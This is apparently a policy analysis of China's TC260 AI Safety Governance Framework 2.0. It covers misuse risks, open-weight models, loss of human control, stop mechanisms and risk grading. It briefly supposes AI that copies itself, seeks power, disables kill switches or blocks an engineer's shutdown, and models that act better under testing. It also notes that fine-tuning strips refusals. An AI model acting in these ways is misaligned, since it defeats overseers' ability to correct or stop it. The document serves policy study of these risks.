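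Version 1.0 covered the risk that people cannot tell whether they are dealing with a machine, which TC260 addressed with labelling. A label does much less against emotional dependence, because users of companion chatbots generally know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. The harm also develops over weeks or months, so a test that checks one answer at a time could pass every reply and still miss it.

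### Whether the countermeasures fit

Sheehan and Singer say the core of version 2.0 is its pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures. They give examples for open-source models, weapons and loss of control, but none for jobs, resources or emotional dependence. SESEC does not list measures for the derivative class either. The measures in version 1.0 and Geopolitechs' general list for version 2.0 still allow a partial assessment.

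In 2024 TC260 listed two technical measures for ethical risks. The first was to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, gender, age, occupation and health. This addresses bias in the model, but it would not stop an employer or a local government from using an accurate model to sort people unfairly. The second was to equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls, which may help when a system goes wrong. Neither measure addresses changing views of work and family.

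Geopolitechs' list for version 2.0 is longer. The technical measures include more explainable models, adversarial training (exposing a model to deceptive inputs so it learns to resist them), watermarks on AI output and kill switches. Each applies to a single model or product, and none would prevent job losses or reduce a data centre's water use.

Some of the other listed measures fit the risks better. Ethical review is an established way to control genetics research. The user guidelines include advice against overuse, which is relevant to both emotional dependence and the loss of independent learning. However, advice is a weak remedy for dependence because it relies on the judgement of the dependent person.

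The fit is worst for labour and resources. A developer can test a model for bias and correct it, but cannot test how much the model contributes to a national fall in demand for labour. A developer that held its product back would probably lose the business to a competitor. The same applies to electricity, where the problem depends more on the number and location of data centres than on the design of any one system.

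TC260 is a cybersecurity standards committee and can do little about jobs or energy through its own standards. The bodies that have since acted on these issues are the State Council, the planning agency, the energy regulator and local governments. By listing the risks, TC260 can draw other departments' attention to them.

Version 3.0 has a separate section of safeguards against derivative risks. It takes up about three pages of the official English text, compared with about five for application risks and four for inherent ones.

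### The 2026 ethics guidance and the rules on human-like AI

TC260 returned to several of these subjects on 19 May 2026, when it published TC260-005, a guideline on ethics and safety in AI applications. SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) provides the committee's explanation in English. The guideline is a voluntary reference for companies, regulators and testing institutions. SESEC expects companies to adopt it partly to reduce their compliance risks.

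The official interpretation describes six areas in which AI applications can do harm:

- human dominance, meaning people's position of control over AI
- public order
- individual perceptions and social values, where AI can lead to overreliance and disconnection
- social polarisation and discrimination
- life, health and fundamental rights
- the environment, which AI can put under "systemic ecological stress"

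Five of the six correspond to derivative risks in version 2.0. For example, human dominance matches loss of control, and overreliance covers both weaker learning and emotional dependence. The exception is life, health and fundamental rights, which includes personal safety and privacy. Employment is missing from the six, although it is the derivative risk that Chinese economic officials have discussed most openly. TC260 may have considered employment a matter for those officials, or decided that it did not belong in an ethics guideline for individual applications.

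TC260 sets out nine principles, including respect for life, fairness, transparency, privacy and human control. Its minimum requirements are more useful to a company. They are to maintain human control, prevent the misuse of data and pay attention to vulnerable groups. TC260 also says that health, social governance, news, finance and the production of knowledge need particular care.

The duties depend on a person's role. Developers should keep their systems transparent, controllable and traceable, and should avoid "focusing solely on metrics". The interpretation does not specify which metrics, but the advice presumably applies to a company that designs a companion chatbot to maximise the time people spend on it. Service providers should guarantee users the right to opt out, collect no more data than they need and have a way to intervene in emergencies. Users should use AI rationally, obey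 the law and protect themselves.

These duties could help with emotional dependence, since a provider can let people leave and can step in when a user is in danger. The interpretation identifies an environmental harm but gives no one a duty to reduce it, and the advice to developers and providers does not cover energy or water.

China now also regulates emotional dependence on AI. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, ten months after version 2.0 listed the risk and eight weeks after TC260 published its voluntary guideline.

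## Misuse: weapons knowledge, cyberattacks and open-source models

In misuse, someone sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier, whereas many of the derivative risks arise from lawful use. Version 1.0 already covered weapons, cyberattacks and ordinary crime. Version 2.0 adds an explanation of how AI could give terrorists weapons knowledge and a warning that criminals could adapt open-source models. It repeats the best-known countermeasure against weapons misuse word for word from 2024.

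### From weapons skills to weapons knowledge

In version 1.0 (2024), TC260 placed weapons under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", one of its three real-world risks. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses, like a chemical used to make both pesticides and nerve agents. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It gave no evidence for the size of this effect and did not explain how a model would get this knowledge.

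The entry was short, but it mattered at the time. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

Version 2.0 gives the weapons risk a new name, which Sheehan and Singer quote as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The phrase appears to mean that governments could lose control over who obtains dangerous knowledge, which they have long tried to restrict through secrecy, licensing and export controls. It does not refer to AI systems escaping human control.

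Version 2.0 describes two ways an AI system can acquire this knowledge, one of which is training. According to Jiang's article in China Daily, it explains that developers often train models on broad, content-rich datasets, which may include foundational knowledge relevant to such weapons. For example, a developer who wants a model to be good at chemistry will train it on a lot of chemistry, some of which is also useful for making weapons.

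The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents or the web for passages related to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers using both those passages and what it learned in training. Companies use the technique so that a model can answer from recent or private documents without further training. Version 2.0 warns, in a passage quoted by Sheehan and Singer, that through this technique "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge".

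The second route is the more useful addition. If retrieval can supply the information, a model may help with a subject that its developer kept out of the training data. It can find scattered material, summarise it and explain the difficult parts to someone without the background to read the originals. A safety test that questions the model without access to documents would miss this risk.

Version 2.0 is also more specific about who might misuse the knowledge. The 2024 entry on weapons referred broadly to "non-experts", and terrorism appeared in a separate entry on crime. The 2025 passage links terrorists directly to weapons knowledge.

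Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training "inevitably" takes in dual-use knowledge. The passage in Jiang's article is more cautious, using "often" for the broad datasets and "may" for the dangerous content. Sheehan and Singer also use the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the wording they quote, like the 2024 text, includes missiles and omits radiological weapons.

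TC260 had already named the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as a risk in version 1.0, and had proposed measures against it. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote a commentary on version 2.0, as saying that the new version brought existential risks, including this one, into policy considerations. That overstates what the revision changed on weapons.

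The misuse of AI for weapons was being openly discussed in China by the summer of 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned of it at the CnAISDA session in July. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the government's later white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but did not address other AI-driven weapons risks or cyber misuse. The framework therefore covers more of these risks than the white paper does.

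Scholars have examined misuse by terrorists in more depth. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security"), a collection of six essays that followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. According to its introduction, large models are changing how people acquire technical abilities and specialist knowledge, which is close to the reasoning of version 2.0. One essay is about domestic ways to reduce the risk, and another is about whether China and the United States can contain it together. The essays are academics' views and carry no official weight.

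### Keeping weapons data out of training

Sheehan and Singer cite one countermeasure to the weapons risk from version 2.0, which is to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. They do not call it new, and item 4.1.2(c) of version 1.0 already includes it in the same words, in a sentence on how developers should strictly select their training data. Anyone who reads only the 2025 text could easily mistake it for a response to that version's new analysis of training data.

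The exclusion addresses only part of the problem that version 2.0 describes. A developer can filter out a document about building a weapon, but foundational knowledge is harder to remove because it also appears in ordinary textbooks and research papers. A model trained without those would be worse at medicine and industrial chemistry. Version 1.0 does not define "sensitive data", so each developer has to decide which scientific material to exclude.

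Filtering the training data does not affect retrieval. If a service can search the web, a document the developer excluded from training may still appear in the search results. To prevent that, the provider would have to control which sources the system searches, or check the questions and answers.

Some other measures in version 1.0 come closer to this. TC260 advised limiting each service to what its users need, removing features that people might abuse, and refusing requests outside a preset scope. For instance, a hospital's assistant that searches only clinical guidelines would be of little use to someone planning a terrorist attack. TC260 also wanted better tracing of the end use of AI systems and stronger "end-use management" by the authorities.

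Even so, the exclusion has one advantage over all of these, because it takes effect before release. Every copy of the model therefore lacks the excluded material, including copies the developer no longer controls.

### Cyberattacks

Cyber misuse appears twice in the 2024 list. In the main entry, TC260 wrote that AI can automate cyberattacks or make them more efficient. Its examples were finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, generating malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks, and tricking people into giving up access (social engineering). TC260 concluded that attacks would require less skill and that defence would become harder. The entry on dual-use technologies also covers cyber weapons that could strike a wide range of targets, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

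There is little sign that version 2.0 changed much on cyberattacks. Sheehan and Singer name three subjects on which it goes deeper, which are open-source models, employment and other social effects, and catastrophic risks. They do not list cyberattacks separately, and SESEC does not mention them among the most significant changes. Little change would be unsurprising, because the 2024 entry was already one of the most concrete in the list, as one would expect from a committee that works mainly on cybersecurity.

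Version 1.0's measures against cyberattacks were weaker than its description of the risk. It has two technical measures under cyberspace risks. One protects a model from interference while it is running, and the other stops AI systems from unlawfully releasing sensitive data. These measures protect the AI system and its data, but they would not stop someone from using a secure model to attack others.

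Limits on features, which TC260 listed under real-world risks, are more relevant but difficult to apply to programming. Security engineers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so they may ask a model the same question. A provider that refuses both will lose the engineer as a customer, while the attacker looks for another model.

After version 2.0 was released, *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against offensive cyber use. TC260 had described this risk more than a year earlier. The finding shows that naming the risk in a voluntary document was not enough to ensure adequate safeguards, though it does not prove that companies ignored the framework, since they may have tried to build safeguards and failed.

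In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its own monitoring of frontier models showed safeguards against misuse improving. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both can be true because a model may refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and still be more dangerous when someone gets past its refusals.

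### Fraud, deepfakes and other crime

Version 1.0 warns that AI could aid ordinary crime, including terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs, by teaching criminal techniques, helping to conceal offences, or creating tools for committing them. Its list of risks does not use the words "fraud" or "deepfake", but TC260 described both in other terms. It warned that false AI-generated content could threaten people's lives and property, and that realistic images, audio and video could defeat face and voice identity checks.

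Geopolitechs gives deepfake scams as an example of an application risk, but its account of the risk classes mixes the two versions, so the example is weak evidence of a change. If version 2.0 does name such scams, it makes an existing concern easier to recognise.

The 2024 measures work better against careless users than against criminals. Labels on AI output help only when they are applied honestly, and a fraudster has good reason to remove them or use software that never adds them. Detection tools would be more useful, since a bank could use them to check whether a voice on the telephone was synthetic. TC260 called for more research into tools that detect AI-generated content, but the purpose it gave was to counter "cognitive warfare". The same tools might well work for banks, but a bank that already doubts its voice checks would do better to ask for a second proof of identity than to wait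 for them.

### Open-source models as a source of risk

Many of these controls depend on a company that runs the model and can see how customers use it. With an open-source model, anyone can download the parameters, alter them and run the model on their own hardware, without going through such a company.

None of the 26 risks in version 1.0 mentions open-source models. The closest entry is on model reuse. Companies commonly build products by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own data, and TC260 warned that security flaws in the original would pass into the products. A company would inherit such a flaw by accident, without knowing about it. This can also happen with closed models if the developer lets customers adapt them. In a related guideline, TC260 advised service providers to review developers' statements of responsibility so that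 they could trace liability back through every model in the chain.

In 2024, TC260 recommended open source as a way to secure the supply chain. Version 2.0 discusses open-source models as a risk in their own right. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open weights, and report two warnings. The first, which expands on the 2024 entry, is that defects in an open model can spread and grow as other developers fine-tune and deploy it. Thousands of products may be built on a popular model, so one vulnerability could put them all at risk.

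The second warning, which does not appear in the 2024 version, is that open-source foundation models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Few criminal groups have the expertise, data and computing power to train a capable model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one takes far less of all three. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can weaken or remove that behaviour while leaving most of a model's abilities intact.

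The next table shows how four measures from version 1.0 apply to a model that a company runs as an online service and to a model that a user has downloaded.

| Measure in version 1.0 | Online service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude sensitive weapons data from training | Reduces what the model knows, but retrieval may supply the rest | Also reduces what it knows, but users can add documents or train it further |
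| Keep the service within a preset scope | The provider can block requests outside it | The user decides what to ask and can remove restrictions |
| Trace the end use of the system | The provider can examine accounts and activity | The developer usually sees nothing |
| End the service when a customer misuses it | The provider can close the account | The developer cannot recall the copy |

Only the exclusion of data still has much effect once the model is on someone else's computer, and even that is less secure.

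### The countermeasure for open models

Sheehan and Singer find the technical response in version 2.0 "unsatisfying". They report only one proposed countermeasure, stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. They still consider the acknowledgement of misuse significant, because the Chinese government had generally supported open models.

Their criticism is fair, and it applies more strongly to the warning about malicious models than to the one about inherited defects. Assessment is a reasonable answer to inherited defects. If testers find a vulnerability in a widely used model, they can alert the companies that built on it, and the developer can publish a corrected version. Assessment does little about malicious models, because a criminal who has trained a model to stop refusing requests doesn't want a correction and will keep using the old version.

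A countermeasure to deliberate misuse would have to come before release, when the developer can still withhold the model. The developer could fine-tune its own model as a criminal might, measure how much help it then gives with weapons or cyberattacks, and use the results to decide whether to publish the parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal from outside China, recommends a similar approach. It would replace the choice between open and closed with tiers of release, based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context. It argues that people too often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown that the conditions for safe release exist.

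The idea that openness needs conditions was already present in Chinese debate. *Open-Source AI*, a Chinese report of July 2025 that promotes open models, raised the question of how to respond to their safety risks and ended with a call to action on "responsible open-source AI". Version 2.0 stops at assessment, perhaps because a stricter measure would have worked against the policy of encouraging open source, or because no method for judging a release was mature enough to recommend. Both explanations fit the text, and both could be true.

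### Open releases since version 2.0

Chinese companies continued to publish their strongest models. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding. The next day Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about AI in the speech. The Wire China suggests that limits on open models may now be necessary.

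Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not regard the open distribution of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM 5.2 as an unacceptable risk. It weighs the possible harms against large benefits. Open release showed that China was closer to the frontier than many people thought, and it put Chinese technology, especially Alibaba's Qwen models, into workflows around the world. China could also expect some goodwill because American companies kept even their older models closed. The conclusion is based on the releases having gone ahead, which is good evidence that officials tolerated them but does not show how carefully anyone tested for misuse beforehand.

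By the autumn there were signs of more caution about how companies release models. In September Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A staged release gives the developer time to find dangerous uses while it can still limit access, and the assessment of inherited flaws does not provide that time. In late October the newsletter covered curbs on offensive cyber use by Kimi, and new Chinese export controls on AI that it described as "not the end of open weight". Export controls can restrict who receives a technology abroad, but they do little to stop a criminal inside China who downloads a model that is already public.

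## Loss of human control over AI

Both versions of the framework describe the risk of losing human control over AI in one sentence, with almost the same wording. Most of the 2025 changes are outside the list of risks. Version 2.0 adds a governance principle, an appendix on trustworthy AI, emergency stop mechanisms, and advice that developers test their models for loss of control.

### One sentence in each version

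Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, quotes the 2025 sentence in Chinese and English in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Jiang gives another English translation.

| Part of the entry | Version 1.0 (official English) | Version 2.0 (as Li and Jiang translate it) |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" | "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control" |
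| Cause | The "fast development of AI technologies" | A sudden leap in intelligence, beyond what people expect |
| What the AI does | Acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power | The same four things, in the same order |
| Outcome | It tries to "seize control from humans" | It competes with humans for control |

The clearest addition is the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Regulators can watch gradual improvement and tighten the rules as AI becomes more capable, but safeguards against a sudden leap have to be in place before anyone knows they are needed. The sentence does not explain what would cause a leap or how developers would recognise one.

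Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) argue in a Fudan University report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), that most work on AI risk assumes a smooth development from narrow AI to general AI and then to superintelligence. They expect breaks in that development, and the sentence in the 2025 framework at least allows for one.

Jiang's translation also includes the words "it cannot be excluded", which have no counterpart in the 2024 English text. This difference may come from the translation. Li quotes the same phrase in Chinese, *bu paichu*, but translates it as "may", and the translators of version 1.0 could have done something similar. In any case, the phrase indicates that something is possible, but not how likely it is. The change from seizing control to competing for it may also come from the translators.

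The new heading begins with self-awareness, an odd emphasis because people can lose control of a system that has none. A regulator who waited for signs of consciousness would miss such cases. Li quotes a 2025 Chinese white paper on AI agent safety that describes a more ordinary failure, in which an agent leaves its intended course because its objective does not match what people wanted, it manages resources badly, or its behaviour drifts over time. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might block an engineer from switching the server off because a stopped server counts as a failure.

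"Loss of control" has other meanings in the framework. Version 1.0 uses it for failures in systems such as self-driving cars after improper use or an outside attack, and version 2.0 uses it for the spread of weapons knowledge. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore exaggerate how much attention the framework gives to AI escaping human control.

### The new governance principle

None of the four governance principles in version 1.0 mentioned human control. Version 2.0 added one that does, titled "Ensure trustworthy application and prevent loss of control" in Tsinghua CISS's translation. It calls for basic principles of trustworthy AI that cover technical safeguards, value alignment and cooperation in governance. It also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that could threaten "the survival and development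 of humanity".

Some of this predates version 2.0. Value alignment means designing AI so that its goals and behaviour fit human values, and TC260 had asked developers in 2024 for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms". The demand for permanent human control goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. But version 1.0 did not explicitly connect loss of control with the survival of humanity, and none of its four principles addressed loss of control.

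Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory considers the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In a commentary on the CAC's website, which Jiang reports, he says the core objective has moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. This overstates the change, because loss of control is itself one of the risks the framework is meant to prevent, and version 1.0 already advised some users to keep AI under human control. But Wang is right that the new principle shows the drafters wanted the subject to guide the whole document.

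Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology explains the principle in nearly the same words as the framework, so Jiang's summary of his commentary adds little about what the principle would require. Sheehan and Singer report his broader claim that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy considerations, which is better supported for loss of control than for weapons. Version 1.0 had one sentence on loss of control and no measure written specifically for it, whereas version 2.0 has a principle and several measures.

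Both men were explaining the framework to the public, Wang on the website of the regulator that guided the drafting. Sheehan and Singer treat such explainers as good evidence of how influential scholars interpret the text, but an imperfect guide to future regulation.

Sheehan and Singer also say version 2.0 reflects a political fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Communist Party's control. The term "human control" is vague enough to cover both concerns. An engineer may worry about a model that resists being switched off, while a party official may worry about any powerful system that the state cannot direct. Both could support the same stop mechanism but disagree about who should operate it.

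### Human control and final decisions

The new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", begins with human control. Sheehan and Singer quote its call for a system of human control at the critical stages of an AI system, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework is voluntary, so these principles are not binding, although Jiang writes that the appendix "mandates" ultimate human control and value alignment.

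The appendix also has a diplomatic purpose. Tsinghua CISS quotes a measure in version 2.0 to promote these basic principles, across technology, ethics and governance, and build a broad international consensus. Other governments could fairly easily accept a sentence about humans making the final decisions, partly because it leaves the difficult details open.

In version 1.0, TC260 gave users in key areas, such as hospitals, most of the responsibility for supervision, and asked service providers to use contracts and consent forms to help them take it on. Yet users have the least power over the technology. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic tool, but it cannot retrain the underlying model or find out what the same model is doing elsewhere.

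The appendix refers instead to the critical stages of AI systems. The quoted sentence does not list these stages, but they could include training and release, when the developer is in charge, as well as everyday use.

Final decision-making authority is easiest to apply when AI makes a recommendation and a person acts on it, as when a bank employee approves a loan. Even then, the person may be unable to exercise that authority in practice. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose drivers are supposed to be ready to take over at any moment. A highly reliable system makes drivers less alert and less able to respond in an emergency.

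Version 1.0 recommended keeping records of rejected AI decisions, which could reveal this problem. If an office has approved every recommendation for a year, its staff may have stopped checking them, although the system may also be very good.

AI agents are harder to supervise through human approval. An agent may take hundreds of small steps between two decisions that a person sees, and a harmful step may look routine. Requiring approval at every step would keep a person in charge but remove most of the reason for using an agent. The developer has to choose which steps need approval, and the phrase "critical stages" offers little help with that choice.

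### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 includes "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" as a countermeasure for "extreme situations" in which ordinary supervision fails. Geopolitechs calls these mechanisms kill switches.

A circuit breaker usually stops a process automatically when some measurement passes a limit, as when a stock exchange suspends trading after a steep fall in prices. One-click control suggests that a person can stop or restrict a system with a single command. A circuit breaker is faster, but someone must decide beforehand what it should measure. A person can respond to a situation that nobody foresaw, if they notice it in time.

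In version 1.0 (2024), TC260 asked for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" in AI systems used in key sectors. That wording could cover either a technical control, such as a kill switch, or a procedure, such as calling the engineer on duty. Version 2.0 is more specific about the mechanism.

The limit to key sectors would also be a weakness if it extended to the new mechanisms, because a sudden leap in ability might well appear first in a developer's laboratory, before any ministry or power company had adopted the model.

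Stop mechanisms work best on a system that runs in a known place and does not resist. But the framework's description of loss of control involves AI that acquires outside resources and copies itself. Switching off the original would leave the copies running, so the operator would have to act before the AI spread. A system that seeks power might try to disable the switch. A developer also cannot switch off downloaded copies of an open-source model.

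Stopping an AI system can also do harm. If a system that manages hospital beds or an electricity grid suddenly shuts down, people may be hurt even though the circuit breaker worked as designed. Version 1.0 recommended a fallback to human methods, which would make a circuit breaker much easier to use because people could manage without the AI. It also advised service providers to make sure a product keeps a minimum level of function when something goes wrong, which would help too. TC260 did not connect either recommendation with loss of control.

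In a passage quoted by Tsinghua CISS, version 2.0 also calls for early risk identification, active prevention, continuous monitoring and a stronger emergency response to keep loss-of-control incidents from happening or growing. Version 1.0 already had emergency plans and drills for AI safety incidents in general. Version 2.0 adds loss of control as a named incident to prepare for, which matters because a drill for a data leak would not teach anyone how to contain an agent that is still acting.

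Li's list of measures against loss of control also includes a passage from version 2.0 on "safety guardrails", which are filters that use rules and classifier models to check a large model's inputs and outputs. They can block attempts to trick the model, data leaks and unwanted answers, and their stated aim is to keep generated content controllable, compliant and safe. Such filters suit China's content rules well, but they would be less effective against an agent that takes harmful actions while each of its messages looks harmless.

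### The missing definition

In work published three months after version 2.0 appeared, Li writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control in AI. He uses the sentence about self-awareness only as a description from which a definition might start. By his own definition, control is lost when an AI system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise and intervene in its operation.

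The word "or" makes this very broad. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed to do what people intended, but few would say it has escaped human control. The second part is closer to the danger the framework describes, since a faulty system is much less threatening while people can still correct it or turn it off. A regulator who used both parts would have to treat ordinary errors and an AI takeover as the same type of event.

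Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of others. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. Li proposes putting the AI system in the place of the armed group.

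The analogy works quite well for agents. A company that sets an agent's goals, pays for its computing power and plans its work would have overall control, but it would not have effective control over a particular step that the agent chose for itself. Most companies that use agents want this arrangement, because an agent that needed an order for every act would save them little work. The legal tests could therefore help a court decide who is responsible for damage. They are less useful to an engineer, because they concern what people ordered and organised rather than whether the system will stop when told to.

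### Tests, thresholds and the authority to stop a system

Version 2.0 does provide for developers to test regularly whether a model could pose a risk of technical loss of control. Li's English version says that developers "will be required" to do this, but the Chinese sentence he quotes has no word for "required", so an English reader could easily mistake the advice for a legal duty.

The test is still an addition to version 1.0, which asked developers for regular safety tests, clear test rules and detailed reports but did not mention testing for loss of control. A developer could have followed all of that advice by checking for bias, privacy leaks and resistance to attack. To follow version 2.0, the same developer would also have to check whether the model could escape supervision.

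The quoted passage does not specify a test method, schedule or pass mark, or what a developer should do with a model that fails. Testers might give a model a chance to copy itself to another machine, or tell it to stop in the middle of a task and see whether it does. They would also have to consider that a capable model might behave better in a test than in use.

A threshold would fill part of this gap by fixing in advance the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. TC260 proposed a registration threshold in 2024 but gave no figure for it. Version 2.0 makes a system's level of intelligence one of the factors in grading risk, according to SESEC. Li, Jiang, and Sheehan and Singer quote passages on loss of control, but none of those passages specifies an ability that should lead a developer to stop.

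Some Chinese work on AI risk uses thresholds. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues describe a risk management framework for frontier AI by Concordia AI, which lists loss of control as one of four kinds of risk, alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks. The framework sets yellow and red lines as thresholds, followed by steps to analyse, evaluate and reduce the risks.

The Fudan paper accepts this approach for ordinary AI but argues that it fails for general AI and superintelligence, because new behaviour emerges unpredictably and nobody can reasonably estimate its probability. This objection is strong against thresholds based on probability, but weaker against those based on behaviour that testers can observe. If a model has copied itself to another machine in a test, the developer can decide not to release it without knowing the chance of a disaster.

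The quoted passages also don't specify who may stop a system. The appendix reserves the final decision for "humans", which could mean the developer, the company that runs the service, the customer or a government official. A developer loses money when it shuts down a popular model, and a customer may depend on that model. An official has less to lose commercially but may not understand the system well enough to act quickly. In an emergency, they could lose time deciding whose responsibility it is to stop the system.

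### Guidance and research in 2026

TC260's voluntary ethics guideline of May 2026 partly divides up this responsibility by giving service providers the duty to intervene in emergencies. Providers are a sensible choice because they run the systems and can usually cut off access fastest, though only to their own services.

The Fudan report, which Yang Qingfeng and colleagues prepared for a forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026, is more speculative. It proposes that humans and highly intelligent machines enter into ethical contracts. Software would monitor the relationship for what the report calls ethical friction. When a conflict arose, the system would suspend the matter, classify it using a logic with four values instead of the usual two, and leave the decision to discussion among people. The report presents this as a way to guarantee that humans keep the final say.

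The proposal is academic and has no official status, but it resembles a circuit breaker in that the process stops first and people decide afterwards. It has a similar weakness, because the contract protects people only if the machine keeps to it or someone can force it to. An AI competing with humans for control might break the contract, and people might be unable to enforce it.

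## How version 2.0 grades risk

In version 2.0, TC260 added a five-level severity scale, from low to extremely serious, to the framework's list of risks. An AI system's level depends on where and how widely people use it and how intelligent it is. TC260 had proposed grading in 2024 but hadn't named any levels. The scale helps regulators and companies with limited staff decide which of the framework's nearly thirty risks to deal with first.

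### The 2024 proposal

In item 5.1 of version 1.0, TC260 proposed that China classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and test them according to their risk levels (AGORA policy database, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, 2024). TC260 did not specify how many levels there would be, who would assign them or how. SESEC therefore credits version 1.0 with only the "concept" of grading.

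The same item proposed registering systems used in specific industries and systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached a certain threshold. Registered systems would have to be able to protect safety throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. Officials could measure computing capacity by counting chips or calculations, but they would need a test to measure reasoning capacity. TC260 specified neither a test nor a figure for the threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.

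China already had a form of registration. MLex noted in 2024 that developers of large models had to file records with the authorities before offering products. Those rules concern services for the public, so a powerful model that a bank or laboratory used only internally could fall outside them but still be covered by TC260's proposal, which depended on capacity and industry.

One of TC260's 2024 guidelines also advised government departments, operators of critical infrastructure and similar users to "conduct risk assessments and grading" before adopting AI. A hospital following this advice would have had to create its own scale, because none was provided.

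### Three factors and five levels

Version 2.0 grades risk by three factors, which are the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. Both SESEC and Sheehan and Singer list them, in slightly different words, but neither defines them. On an ordinary reading, the scenario is the setting and purpose of use, such as diagnosing patients or recommending films, and the scale is how many people or organisations depend on the system.

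Level of intelligence is harder to interpret. It could mean how well a system performs difficult tasks or how much it does without human approval, and the two can differ greatly. A highly capable model that only writes advice may be less dangerous than a less capable one that can open valves at a chemical plant.

A separate Chinese standard grades the intelligence of consumer devices. The Hong Kong news service etnet reports in *AI終端智能化分級國標出爐* (2026) ("National Standard for Grading the Intelligence of AI Devices Released") that several ministries issued it in May 2026 for phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. Its four levels are L1 (response), L2 (tool), L3 (assistance) and L4 (collaboration). The ministries will define L4 more fully in later revisions, as the industry develops. The scale measures ability, and L3 earphones may pose very little danger,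 so it could inform only one of TC260's factors.

The names of the five risk levels are more familiar to Chinese officials because four of them are the terms that Chinese law uses to grade emergencies and accidents. The table shows how many deaths put a workplace accident in each category under the State Council's 2007 rules, which also count serious injuries and economic losses.

| Risk level in version 2.0 | Chinese term | Deaths in a workplace accident of the same name |
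|---|---|---|
| Low | 低 | No equivalent |
| Moderate | 一般 | Up to 2 |
| Considerable | 较大 | 3 to 9 |
| Major | 重大 | 10 to 29 |
| Extremely serious | 特别重大 | 30 or more |

SESEC reports no such numbers for AI. The accident numbers would also be hard to apply to AI, because investigators classify an accident after it happens, whereas an AI risk has to be graded beforehand. But an official who reads that a risk is "major" will probably think of an event on roughly that scale.

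The 2025 scale also grades risks, whereas in 2024 TC260 wrote about grading AI systems. The national standard now in preparation has "application" in its title. Applications are probably the most practical unit to grade, since the same model can draft a birthday poem in one product and read X-rays in another. Grading by application works less well for a model that nobody has used yet.

### How the factors combine

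The release notice for version 2.0 makes the modest claim that the new version "researches and explores risk grading", according to the translation in GMT8 Press' *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released*. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and neither they nor SESEC report a formula for combining three factors into one level.

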